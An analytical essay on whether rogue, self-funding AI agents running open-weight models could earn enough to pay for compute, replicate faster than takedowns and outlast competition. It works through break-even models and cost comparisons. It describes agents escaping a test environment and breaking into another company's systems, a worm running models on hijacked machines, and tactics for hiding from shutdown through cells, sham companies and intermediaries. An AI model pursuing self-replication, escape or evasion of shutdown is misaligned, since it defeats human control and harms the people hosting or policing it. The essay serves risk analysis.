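# Would rogue AI agents running on open-weight models be outcompeted?

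## What is a rogue open-weight agent, and why would it need to earn money?

A rogue open-weight agent is an AI system that runs on a freely downloadable model, carries out long tasks by itself and is not controlled by any person or organisation. Some AI safety researchers expect that such agents could earn money online and use it to rent computers and run more copies of themselves, until nobody can shut them all down. Sceptics reply that the agents would stay marginal, because lawful firms use stronger models and the people hunting the agents have more resources. The dispute is largely economic, and depends on whether an agent can earn enough to pay for its computers and how long each copy lasts before somebody finds it.

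### Models, agents and control

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs such as a question into outputs such as an answer. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are a huge collection of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can then modify the model without restriction and remove its safeguards fairly easily, and that the release is irreversible.

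Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly stay on their developers' own machines. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The company can therefore watch what customers do and cut them off. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Much of the sceptical case rests on this gap, called the open-weight lag.

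An AI agent is a model with tools and a goal. It plans and acts over many steps with little or no human oversight, writing files, using websites, running code and handing work to other agents. What it must copy to replicate itself depends on the kind of model it runs on. In the replication experiments of *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an agent on a closed model had to copy only its own program and settings, since the copy could keep calling the same API. An agent on an open model also had to copy the weights and start them on new hardware, and the researchers gave each such instance four data-centre GPUs, the processors that run large models. The closed-model copy is lighter and faster to launch but, unlike the open-model copy, stops working when the developer closes the account. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that once open models can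 support capable agents, control through proprietary platforms "drops to zero" and the supply of computing power limits the agents' spread.

The press uses "rogue" more loosely than this debate requires. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) is typical of the coverage. Yet the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, as the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, and in the last resort somebody could have pulled the plug. OpenAI had not approved what its agents did, but it owned the machines they ran on. A rogue agent in the strict sense has no such owner. The word describes who controls the agent and implies nothing about its conduct, so an agent that honestly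 translates manuals for a living could be rogue. (Ball draws the line elsewhere. He calls agents that pay their own way and have no owner "self-sovereign", and keeps "rogue" for those that misbehave.)

Three arrangements are easy to confuse. First, a person can run a business on an open model, such as a bookkeeping service in which an agent does all the work. Even if the owner barely supervises it, this agent is not rogue, because the owner pays the bills, keeps the profit and can switch it off. Second, a person can launch an agent and fund it without expecting it to earn anything. Ball reports meeting people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release swarms of agents as performance art or because they are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. Competition from better models will not remove these agents, however unprofitable they are, as long as their sponsors have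 the money and patience to keep funding them. Third, a rogue agent can be unsponsored, meaning that no human pays its running costs, so it must cover them itself or stop running. The argument that competitors would leave rogue agents without enough income to survive applies with full force only to unsponsored agents.

Running costs matter because a large language model uses expensive hardware and electricity for every hour it operates. Ordinary malicious software needs only a small share of somebody's processor, and a million copies cost its author hardly more than one. Ball regards the cost of running a model as the only limit on copying that lies in the technology itself, and expects that people will have to devise most of the other limits and enforce them through institutions. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into obtaining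 resources, extracting the model's weights, copying onto new computers and persisting there for long periods. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't need to extract the weights, because they are already public, but it still has to obtain resources.

### Segerie's case

The concern has been known as "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) since 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested early agents, used the term for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) warned about ARA in open models in particular.

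In Segerie's account, an agent that copies itself has to open an account with a cloud provider, pay for a virtual machine (a rented share of a computer in a data centre), install the weights on it and start them up. Most of these steps are routine system administration, but payment is the hard one. Segerie supposes that a GPU rents for one dollar an hour. If an agent can earn that much every hour without help, he argues, the number of copies would grow more or less exponentially. He expects the number to level off eventually, but thinks the copies would persist as something like an endemic virus.

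Once a capable model circulates on file-sharing networks, nobody can delete it. Rebooting every machine at every cloud provider would not be enough, according to Segerie, because individuals could download the model and launch it again, or an agent could lie dormant on a private computer and spread from there. The surviving copies would then undergo selection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument, that copies better at evading detection or making money will replace those that are worse at it. Segerie gives a 60 per cent chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if agents reach the stage of full adaptation, which for him includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. He is much less sure about earlier stages. He writes that the first such agents will probably be "very dumb" and that society could stop them if they caused enough disruption. His estimate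 of the timing ranged from six months to five years, a period that has not ended as of late 2026.

The claim that the weights can't be recalled is the firmest part of this argument, but it shows only that rogue agents could always come back. A file on a hard disk costs nothing to keep and does nothing until somebody, or some other agent, supplies a processor to run it. How many agents are running on a given day depends on money. The step from the hourly dollar to exponential growth also has a gap, because an agent that earns exactly its rent can keep running but can't pay for a second machine. Growth needs a surplus, and the size of that surplus matters a good deal.

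### The conditions for paying its own way and persisting

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the argument more precise. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources it needs to run, and that acts through digital interfaces without needing continued human participation. It describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

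At Level 1 the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor provides the accounts, computing power and means of payment. Ending the process or revoking the passwords shuts it down. A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own money and covers its costs. Qu and colleagues have in mind a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the secret key can control without giving a name. Such an agent can have plenty of money and still be easy to shut down, because it runs on one host or through one account, which the provider can close whatever the wallet's balance. A Level 3 agent avoids this by launching new instances on other machines and passing on its keys, memory and instructions, so the lineage can survive the loss of any single copy. At Level 4 the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules or it loses a source of income. It tests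 each change before adopting it and reverses those that fail.

The passage from Level 1 to Level 2 is the break-even condition. Over some period, such as a day or a week, expected revenue must at least equal the full cost of operating:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

The terms on the right are these:

- $C_{\text{inf}}$ is inference, the cost of running the model. An agent on a closed model pays the developer for each piece of text processed; one that runs its own weights pays for GPU time.
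- $C_{\text{tool}}$ covers outside services, including calls to other companies' models.
- $C_{\text{cloud}}$ is the rent for servers and storage.
- $C_{\text{tx}}$ is the fees on payments, chiefly for cryptocurrency transactions.
- $C_{\text{retry}}$ is the waste from failures: work that the agent has paid to produce and has to do again or cannot sell.

For an agent on an open model, the GPU bill is likely to be the largest expense. At Segerie's price, the four GPUs per instance in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* would cost four dollars an hour, or about 35,000 dollars a year, though smaller models need much less. A seller's profit depends on the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs less to run can therefore cost more per sale if it fails often. For example, if an attempt costs two dollars and one in four produces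 something a customer will pay for, each sale costs eight dollars.

Revenue on the left side of the formula is an expected value over a period, so an agent with reserves can survive bad days. Qu and colleagues stress that the agent also doesn't need to be good at everything, because making a profit in one narrow field, or only intermittently, would be enough. But they accept that the difficulty of covering costs helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote in April 2026. How much agents have actually earned can't be worked out from the formula and has to be measured in experiments.

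The step to Level 3 brings in a race. The takedown rate is the rate at which providers, platforms or police find running copies and shut them down. A lineage persists when new copies appear faster than that:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If a copy lasts ten days on average, it has to launch more than one working successor in that time.

Neither condition is enough on its own. An agent that earns 1.10 dollars an hour and pays 1.00 dollar an hour in costs passes the break-even test, with a surplus of 2.40 dollars a day. If starting another copy costs 24 dollars, for a day's rent in advance, the agent needs ten days to save for one successor. If providers find copies after eight days on average, the lineage shrinks even though every member is profitable. At 1.50 dollars an hour, the agent could afford a successor every two days, and the lineage would grow. In general,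 a copy with a daily surplus $s$ can fund at most $s/K$ successors a day, where $K$ is the cost of starting one. For agents funded only by their earnings, $s/K$ has to exceed the takedown rate, which is a stricter requirement than breaking even. An agent that only just covers its costs cannot fund any successors, so the first successful takedown ends it.

An agent whose copies each lose money can't make up the losses by copying itself faster. It only runs out of money sooner, unless a sponsor adds more, in which case it is no longer unsponsored. If an agent starts with $10,000 and each copy loses 20 cents an hour, a hundred copies would use up the money in about three weeks, and a thousand in about two days.

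A small population of agents can also die out by chance. If each copy spawns new copies at twice the rate at which it disappears, independently of the others, a lineage that starts with one copy still dies out half the time. Starting with ten copies reduces the risk to about one in a thousand. That figure understates the risk, however, because a provider that recognises one copy may close the accounts of all the others on the same day.

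Qu and colleagues also consider who would get the surplus, and some of the arrangements they describe fall between sponsored and unsponsored agents. Each copy might have its own wallet, in which case the developer gives up both control and profit. The copies might share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy might keep what it needs and pass part of the excess to the developer, as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues think the versions that pay the developer are more likely to come early. If they are right, the first agents to cover their own costs will probably still earn money for a person, and agents with no owner at all may arrive later, when a developer loses interest or control.

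A rogue agent could avoid paying rent by taking over other people's machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic suggesting that small models may be months away from copying themselves across poorly secured household devices, though slowly, with a doubling time of days. The evidence is preliminary. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the small models managed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, and stronger models passed only simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps. An agent of this type would have almost no bills, so it would hardly need to earn money to break even. It would still be in a race against takedown by the devices' owners and their internet providers.

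## What exactly is the argument that such agents would stay marginal?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented on Segerie's essay on the forum LessWrong that he did not find autonomous replication "a very compelling threat model". He argued that agents at the fringes of human society would have to fight off constant efforts to detect them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power. Any that grew big enough to spend serious money would have to fool the police as well.

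Ngo thought superintelligent systems could do all of this. His doubts were about models of roughly human or slightly superhuman ability. While a few rogue copies of such a model struggle to survive, people will be deliberately running millions of other models, some of them possibly misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and some of them doing AI research. He worried more about those models, and about AI subverting important institutions. He compared rogue agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea would be a problem, but a smaller one, and it would fall further behind as the race went on.

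Ngo also thought people had misread the tests. Researchers introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is easy to measure and roughly tracks more dangerous abilities. Ngo considered it a low bar, since most people could manage to buy computing power, while the attacks that worried him would take expert hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected that replication probably takes the skills of a decent software engineer, and Ngo said he was probably right.

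Ngo argues in this exchange that a rogue agent could not "stay relevant", but he does not claim that it would be unable to cover its expenses. An agent two years behind the frontier has no influence on the race between laboratories, but it may still be solvent.

### Why competitors matter to an agent that only wants to cover its costs

The economic half of the sceptical case comes mostly from LessWrong comments from mid-2026. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a post on the forum, describes a scenario in which an open model told to earn as much as possible can cover its computing costs and make a modest profit, so people launch huge numbers of these agents. The post gives about a 35 per cent chance that something vaguely like this happens in the next few years.

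One commenter replied with a version of the argument that rests on costs alone, writing that "labor's value is relative, not absolute". Even if the open model were the best on the market, a lone copy would have to compete with copies owned by companies, which have business connections and economies of scale in computing power, storage and electricity. Any of these companies could start another copy for less than the lone agent pays to keep itself running. The commenter thought that crime wouldn't help the agent compete either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would corner that market with the same advantages on a smaller scale.

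Another commenter focused on capability relative to competitors. Someone who had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire with it, because its closest competitors were Markov chains, simple programs that choose each word based on the previous few. Today, a business built on GPT-3 would quickly lose its customers to people with the same idea and a current model, even though GPT-3 is no worse than it was. The commenter thought the same mechanism explained why few people actually live on the "passive income with AI" that clickbait articles promise.

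The GPT-3 comparison exaggerates the agents' handicap. GPT-3 is six years old, whereas open-weight models probably trail closed ones by no more than a year. One of the current models that the commenter expected to beat a GPT-3 business, Kimi K3, is itself open-weight, so a rogue agent could in principle run it. The commenter's better point is that running it is difficult and expensive. An ordinary user can make do with a smaller model, but an agent that has to buy its own hosting competes with everyone else who wants to use the machines.

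That competition makes an agent's survival depend on its relative capability. In most labour markets a less productive worker earns less but can still afford food, because more productive workers don't bid up its price. An AI agent needs GPU time, which its competitors also want. Suppose a firm with a frontier model can earn five dollars an hour from a GPU and a rogue agent with an open model can earn three. If GPUs are scarce, firms will bid the rent up towards five dollars, and the agent can no longer afford it, even though its work still earns three dollars an hour. If GPUs are plentiful and the rent stays at Segerie's one dollar, both can cover it. The argument therefore depends on a shortage of GPUs or of customers, and it is weaker for old or awkward hardware that the firms don't want.

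A reply to Segerie in the original discussion described how the squeeze would come about. Before any agent can run a business by itself, companies will be running the same business with agents under human control. They will rent more and more computers and let the agents handle more of the work, including launching new copies. Their competition will push down the price of AI services, push up the cost of computing power, or both, until the two are equal and no profit is left for an agent with no owner. (The commenter did not find this reassuring. Companies could arrive at much the same technology without crossing any line at which somebody would stop them.)

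### Five premises

Together, these statements form an argument with five premises. Few of the sceptics assert all five, and Ngo's comments contain nothing about the price of AI services.

1. Weaker models: rogue agents run on less capable models than the firms they compete with and the people who hunt them, and this remains so.
2. Higher costs: a rogue agent pays more for a given amount of useful work than a large lawful operator does.
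3. Returns competed away: wherever AI can do a job at a profit, more suppliers enter until the price barely covers the costs of an efficient one.
4. Exclusion by platforms: cloud providers, payment firms and marketplaces refuse customers who cannot show a legal identity, or close their accounts.
5. Better-resourced defenders: companies and governments can spend more on finding and removing rogue agents than the agents can spend on hiding.

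The premise about weaker models is true in late 2026, but the reason Ngo gives for expecting it to stay true is doubtful. Open-model developers are short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A rogue agent that had to train its own successor would have far fewer resources than any of these companies, but it can instead download the next open model on the day of its release. Segerie also replied to Ngo that agents would benefit from the open-source community's work on compressing models and running them on cheaper hardware. An agent that upgrades by downloading open models stays as far behind the frontier as those models are, and that gap need not grow. If developers stopped releasing strong open models, the agents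 would be left with the models already released, and Ngo's argument would be much stronger.

The lag may also come to matter less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that the developers who spend the most will eventually have little advantage in capability over those with modest budgets, and a research brief, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), restates the case for a wider audience. The researchers compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data. Their conclusion is a forecast about averages over many tasks. In a contest with one winner, such as trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can still win most of the reward. If the gap shrinks for routine work that many models do adequately, the sceptics' argument would depend on the agents' higher costs.

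The premise about costs assumes that the agent buys its computing power. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. Their worm ran open-weight models on the computers it had broken into in a laboratory network. An agent like this doesn't pay for computing power, so a competitor's bulk discount gives the competitor no cost advantage over it.

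Exclusion is also disputed. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Someone in the discussion replied that he had rented three eight-GPU servers the week before without any identity check.

Defenders' greater wealth only helps if they are willing to spend it. One participant in the discussion put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at around 60 per cent. He knew of no law anywhere that forbids them to exist, and expected little effort against agents that mostly left people alone. Segerie had a similar doubt, and thought regulation aimed at rogue agents would also hinder useful ones. If they are right, the agents most likely to persist are those that are harmless, at least at first, because nobody has much reason to pay to remove them.

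### What each conclusion depends on

Sceptics draw three conclusions from these premises. The no-survival claim is that unsponsored agents die out because they cannot cover their costs. The small-share claim is that some survive but hold a negligible share of income and computing power. The low-harm claim is that any survivors do little damage beyond what would happen anyway. The comment about relative labour makes the no-survival claim outright, on the grounds that the market is too saturated for a lone agent to survive. Ngo defends a position between the small-share and low-harm claims.

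With $s$ again for a copy's daily surplus and $K$ for the cost of starting another, earnings in line of business $i$ cannot replace the lost copies when

$$\frac{s_i}{K_i} < \lambda_{\text{takedown},i}$$

The no-survival claim is true only if this holds for every line of business open to the agents, legal or illegal. Weaker models, higher costs and competition all reduce the surplus. Platforms that exclude the agents reduce it further by cutting off customers, and they raise the cost of starting a copy, since each one then needs a false identity or a human front. Better-resourced defenders raise the takedown rate.

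The claim that rogue agents could not survive needs more than competition to support it. Even when competition has driven profits to zero, a supplier with ordinary costs breaks even, and so would an agent with ordinary costs. Sceptics could add that the agent would lose money because it has higher costs or a worse model than the suppliers who set the price. Or they could add that some of the agent's copies would be taken down, since an agent that only breaks even cannot replace them. Weak enforcement would therefore be enough where competition is fierce, but a profitable niche would require strong enforcement.

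| Conclusion | Premises it depends on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No-survival | Returns competed away, together with weaker models, higher costs or steady takedowns, in every line of business. Without competition, exclusion and takedowns have to be strong enough by themselves. | A single niche in which a lineage replaces its losses |
| Small-share | Weaker models or higher costs across most of the economy, or exclusion from most computing power, while lawful use of AI keeps growing | Rogue agents growing faster than lawful AI for several years |
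| Low-harm | Better-resourced defenders, plus the assumption that damage depends on an agent's resources or that other offenders would have done it anyway | A small population that does serious damage of a new kind |

The no-survival claim is the easiest of the three to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Even if the claim is true, a lineage that starts with a donation and runs out of money after three weeks can do harm in that time. The claim also doesn't cover agents whose backers keep funding them. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* mentions states and terrorist groups that might launch agents against an enemy and top up their funds. Such sponsors would spend less if their agents earned back part of their cost.

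The low-harm claim depends on a link between an agent's resources and the damage it can do, which none of the five premises establishes. Ngo came closest to providing one when Segerie suggested that rogue agents might be permanently annoying and that people would die. Ngo replied that this was incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI. That may be true, but the low-harm claim compares a world with rogue agents to one without them, and both would have the general benefits of AI.

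### Persisting and competing

The most useful reply to Ngo came from the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who granted most of the economic argument but defended one claim, that rogue AIs of about human level could be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. He wrote that "absent slowdowns or alignment problems or regulatory obstacles", it would be surprising if rogue agents could compete with legitimate organisations that have many more GPUs. He did not claim that the agents could hold 5 per cent or more of the world's GPUs, and he expected their position to worsen as producers handled new chips more carefully. He also did not regard fairly dumb agents replicating their way to a massive disaster as a key threat.

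Wijk's reasons are about how such agents could hide. Agents with money could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up sham AI companies. They could find data-centre operators who ask few questions, or put small installations in ordinary office buildings, where their power use would attract little notice. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security. Wijk noted that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very difficult to eradicate, even for opponents who devote great resources to it.

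The cells matter because enforcement can remove nearly all of them and still fail to eliminate the population. Suppose there are a hundred cells and the police have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one within a year. If the discoveries are independent, about five cells survive, and the chance of catching all hundred is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. These estimates depend heavily on independence, which may not hold because copies of a single model are quite likely to make the same mistakes.

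To persist, rogue agents only need some copies somewhere to replace their losses, but to compete they need customers, a reputation, growing expenditure and a model good enough to win business from other suppliers, all of which make them easier to notice. Ngo remarked that rogue agents become more detectable as they have more labour, which he meant as a point against them. This does count against agents that want to grow, but it gives agents that only need to persist a reason to stay small. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents built with popular open-source software such as OpenClaw, similarly separates the questions of how hard self-replication would be to prevent, how hard it would be to shut down and how much harm it would do.

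A population can grow quickly while becoming less important. If the computing power used by rogue agents doubles every year and the world's total for AI triples, then after five years the agents have 32 times as much as at the start, but the total is 243 times as large. A share of 0.1 per cent would have fallen to about 0.013 per cent. Somebody who measures the danger by the agents' share of computing power would conclude that it had fallen, even though a company could be under attack by 32 times as many agents.

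Sceptics and critics disagree less about the share of computing power rogue agents would hold than the tone of the debate suggests. One sceptic on LessWrong forecast in 2026 that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 per cent of the computing power used for running AI models, which is compatible with everything Wijk wrote. METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do, went further than Wijk. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's analysis of "rogue replication" found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying at large scale, potentially to millions of human-equivalents, with scams as one source of income. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that rogue agents would not survive, but it could still be consistent with a small share if people deliberately run as many models as Ngo expects.

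In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give the AIs the advantage if they coordinated against us. But his argument covers all AI systems, most of which will be running because somebody deployed them, so it supports Ngo's view of where the greater danger lies at least as much as Segerie's.

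If a population of rogue agents persisted, defending against it would be a permanent expense. Guan and colleagues note that their worm has no central machine to switch off, and that when a computer resists one copy, others try again by different routes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may have to release their own agents onto the internet to act as white blood cells. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that such protection would be enough against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expects well-behaved systems to fail as defenders in many scenarios, partly because attack may be easier than defence and partly because people may not trust these systems enough to let them act. Byrnes has more powerful systems in mind than the first agents that might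 pay for their own computing, so his pessimism doesn't directly apply to them.

His point about trust helps explain why Wijk mentioned alignment problems among his exceptions. A company that cannot rely on its strongest model may not deploy it, and rogue agents would then face weaker competitors and pursuers. Regulation that binds only lawful firms could have the same effect. The LessWrong sceptic with the 1 per cent forecast made a similar exception for a world in which AI companies are forced not to deploy their frontier models.

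A general slowdown would let rogue agents gain share if they kept growing. If the world's total stopped growing while they doubled every year, their share would rise from 0.1 per cent to 3.2 per cent in five years. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate a pause in AI development could also easily throttle rogue agents. Greenblatt was less sure, because ordinary AI projects need human employees, which makes them easier to track and shut down than agents that work without any. He put the chance that Ngo was right at about 60 per cent, but guessed that quite powerful rogue AIs might make a serious attempt to slow down 20 per cent less likely to work.

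## Can an agent on an open model undercut firms with stronger ones?

A rogue agent could stay in business in a lawful market even with a weaker model or higher costs. A weak model that is cheap enough can finish a job for less than a strong one, and a supplier with high costs can still make money while prices are high.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag by finding how long ago a closed model first scored as high as a given open model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. The strongest open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released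 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A rogue agent would likewise fall a day further behind each day until somebody released a better model for it to download.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the leading models since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

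Government testers have found longer lags. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only cyber skills. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models process and companies bill for.) The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing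 conclusions about other skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

Open models do well in some comparisons. In July 2026 Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of the evaluation site Arena while costing 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Open models are probably further behind at the work an agent would sell than such rankings suggest, since developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, for the kinds of task that well-known tests contain. But their work is still good enough to sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent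 tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above 65 billion dollars.

### What it costs to run one

An agent can buy an open model's output by the token from a hosting company, or rent GPUs and run the weights itself. Buying tokens is cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of one of UK AISI's long simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

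Prices per token can mislead, because one model may need more tokens than another to do the same job. The institute also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This method favours the open models because it excludes tasks they sometimes failed. The Opus models are also expensive, and small closed models come much closer to open ones on cost. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and found the open model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

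Running the weights takes far more money up front. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compressed to four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's Rubin R200, one of the newest data-centre GPUs, has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so the weights alone would need five GPUs. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a practical server might have eight. At Segerie's price of one dollar an hour per GPU, eight would cost about $70,000 a year. He chose that round number for the sake of argument, and new hardware is unlikely to be that cheap. At four dollars an hour, the eight GPUs would cost about $280,000 a year.

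Smaller models avoid most of this expense. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3 and, at four bits each, fits on a good consumer graphics card. But it is much less capable, scoring 20 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year. An agent that saves money this way may therefore be closer to a year behind than three or four months.

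Large hosts also have the advantage of processing many conversations at once. For each token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. This takes about as long for dozens of conversations as for one, so a host that processes many together gets more tokens from the same hardware. Suppose a server costs $32 an hour. If it works on one job at 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at $178 per million. If it handles 200 jobs at once at 40 tokens a second each, it produces 28.8 million tokens an hour, at $1.11 per million. These speeds are invented, but the effect is real and very large. It has limits, since each conversation also takes up memory of its own. Many of the largest models use only part of their weights for any one token, and different conversations use different parts, so a host needs a lot of traffic to get the full benefit.

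A rogue agent can get the same saving if it has 200 jobs to do at once, but a new business without customers seldom does. Several copies could share a server, but then one takedown could end them all. Splitting into a hundred cells, as Wijk suggested, protects the population but leaves each cell with an underused server. The agent could also buy tokens from a commercial host at the same price as everyone else. This nearly eliminates its cost disadvantage, but makes it depend on an account that the host can close. The premise that rogue agents have higher costs therefore holds partly because platforms exclude them. Where nobody checks customers' identities, the agent's computing need not cost much more than a lawful firm's.

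### The price of a finished job

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these handicaps combine. A lawful firm pays $2 each time its frontier model attempts a job, and the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so each success costs $2.50. A rogue agent pays $1 per attempt for an open model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so each success also costs $2.50. But the agent also has to pay for concealment, such as false identities, intermediaries and servers that it abandons. If this adds 30 per cent to its costs, each attempt costs $1.30 and each success $3.25.

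If competition has driven the price of the job down to $2.50, the agent loses 75 cents on every sale. If customers are still paying the $30 that a human would charge, it makes $26.75, and its inferior model hardly matters. In general, with $c$ for the cost of an attempt, $h$ for the overhead, $p$ for the probability of success and $P$ for the price, the agent makes money on a job when

$$P > \frac{c\,(1+h)}{p}$$

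This formula understates the cost of using a weak model in two ways. First, it assumes that the agent recognises its failures and discards them. If the agent and the firm deliver their failures instead, and each failure costs $5 in refunds and lost custom, the firm's cost per success rises to $3.75 and the agent's to $10.75. Second, the formula treats the probability of success as fixed, although it falls as jobs get longer. If a job has three such parts and all of them must succeed in one run, the firm's model succeeds 51 per cent of the time, at $11.72 per success, while the agent's succeeds 6.4 per cent of the time, at about $61. If the agent can check each part before starting the next, its cost is only $9.75. A weak model is therefore at the least disadvantage in short jobs whose results a program can verify.

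The agent's competitors can also use open models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were too expensive. A firm that runs the same model as the agent but doesn't have to hide can do the job for $2.50, or less if it has many customers. On the British cost figures, an agent running GLM-5.2 spends $6.12 a task, and its costs could more than double and still match those of a firm using Opus 4.6 at $15.17, but it could not match a law-abiding user of GLM-5.2. Cheap open models lower the agent's costs, but they soon lower the price of whatever it sells too.

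So the agent needs a price that has not yet fallen to an efficient supplier's cost. Suppose closed models become able to do a $30 job, and the price then halves at a fixed interval until it reaches $2.50. Open models can do the job four or eight months after closed models, and the agent's cost stays at $3.25.

| Time for the price to halve | Price after four months | Profitable period with a four-month lag | Profitable period with an eight-month lag |
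|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.50 | None | None |
| 2 months | $7.50 | 2.4 months | None |
| 6 months | $18.90 | 15 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | $23.80 | 34 months | 30 months |

With a four-month lag, the agent misses the profitable period entirely only if the price halves faster than about every five weeks. With an eight-month lag, it misses the period even if the price halves only every eleven weeks. Whether weaker models and higher costs keep rogue agents out of lawful work therefore depends on how fast prices fall as well as on the lag. Each improvement in open models could also make new jobs possible as older ones stop paying, so an agent could support itself on a series of temporary profits for as long as AI keeps advancing.

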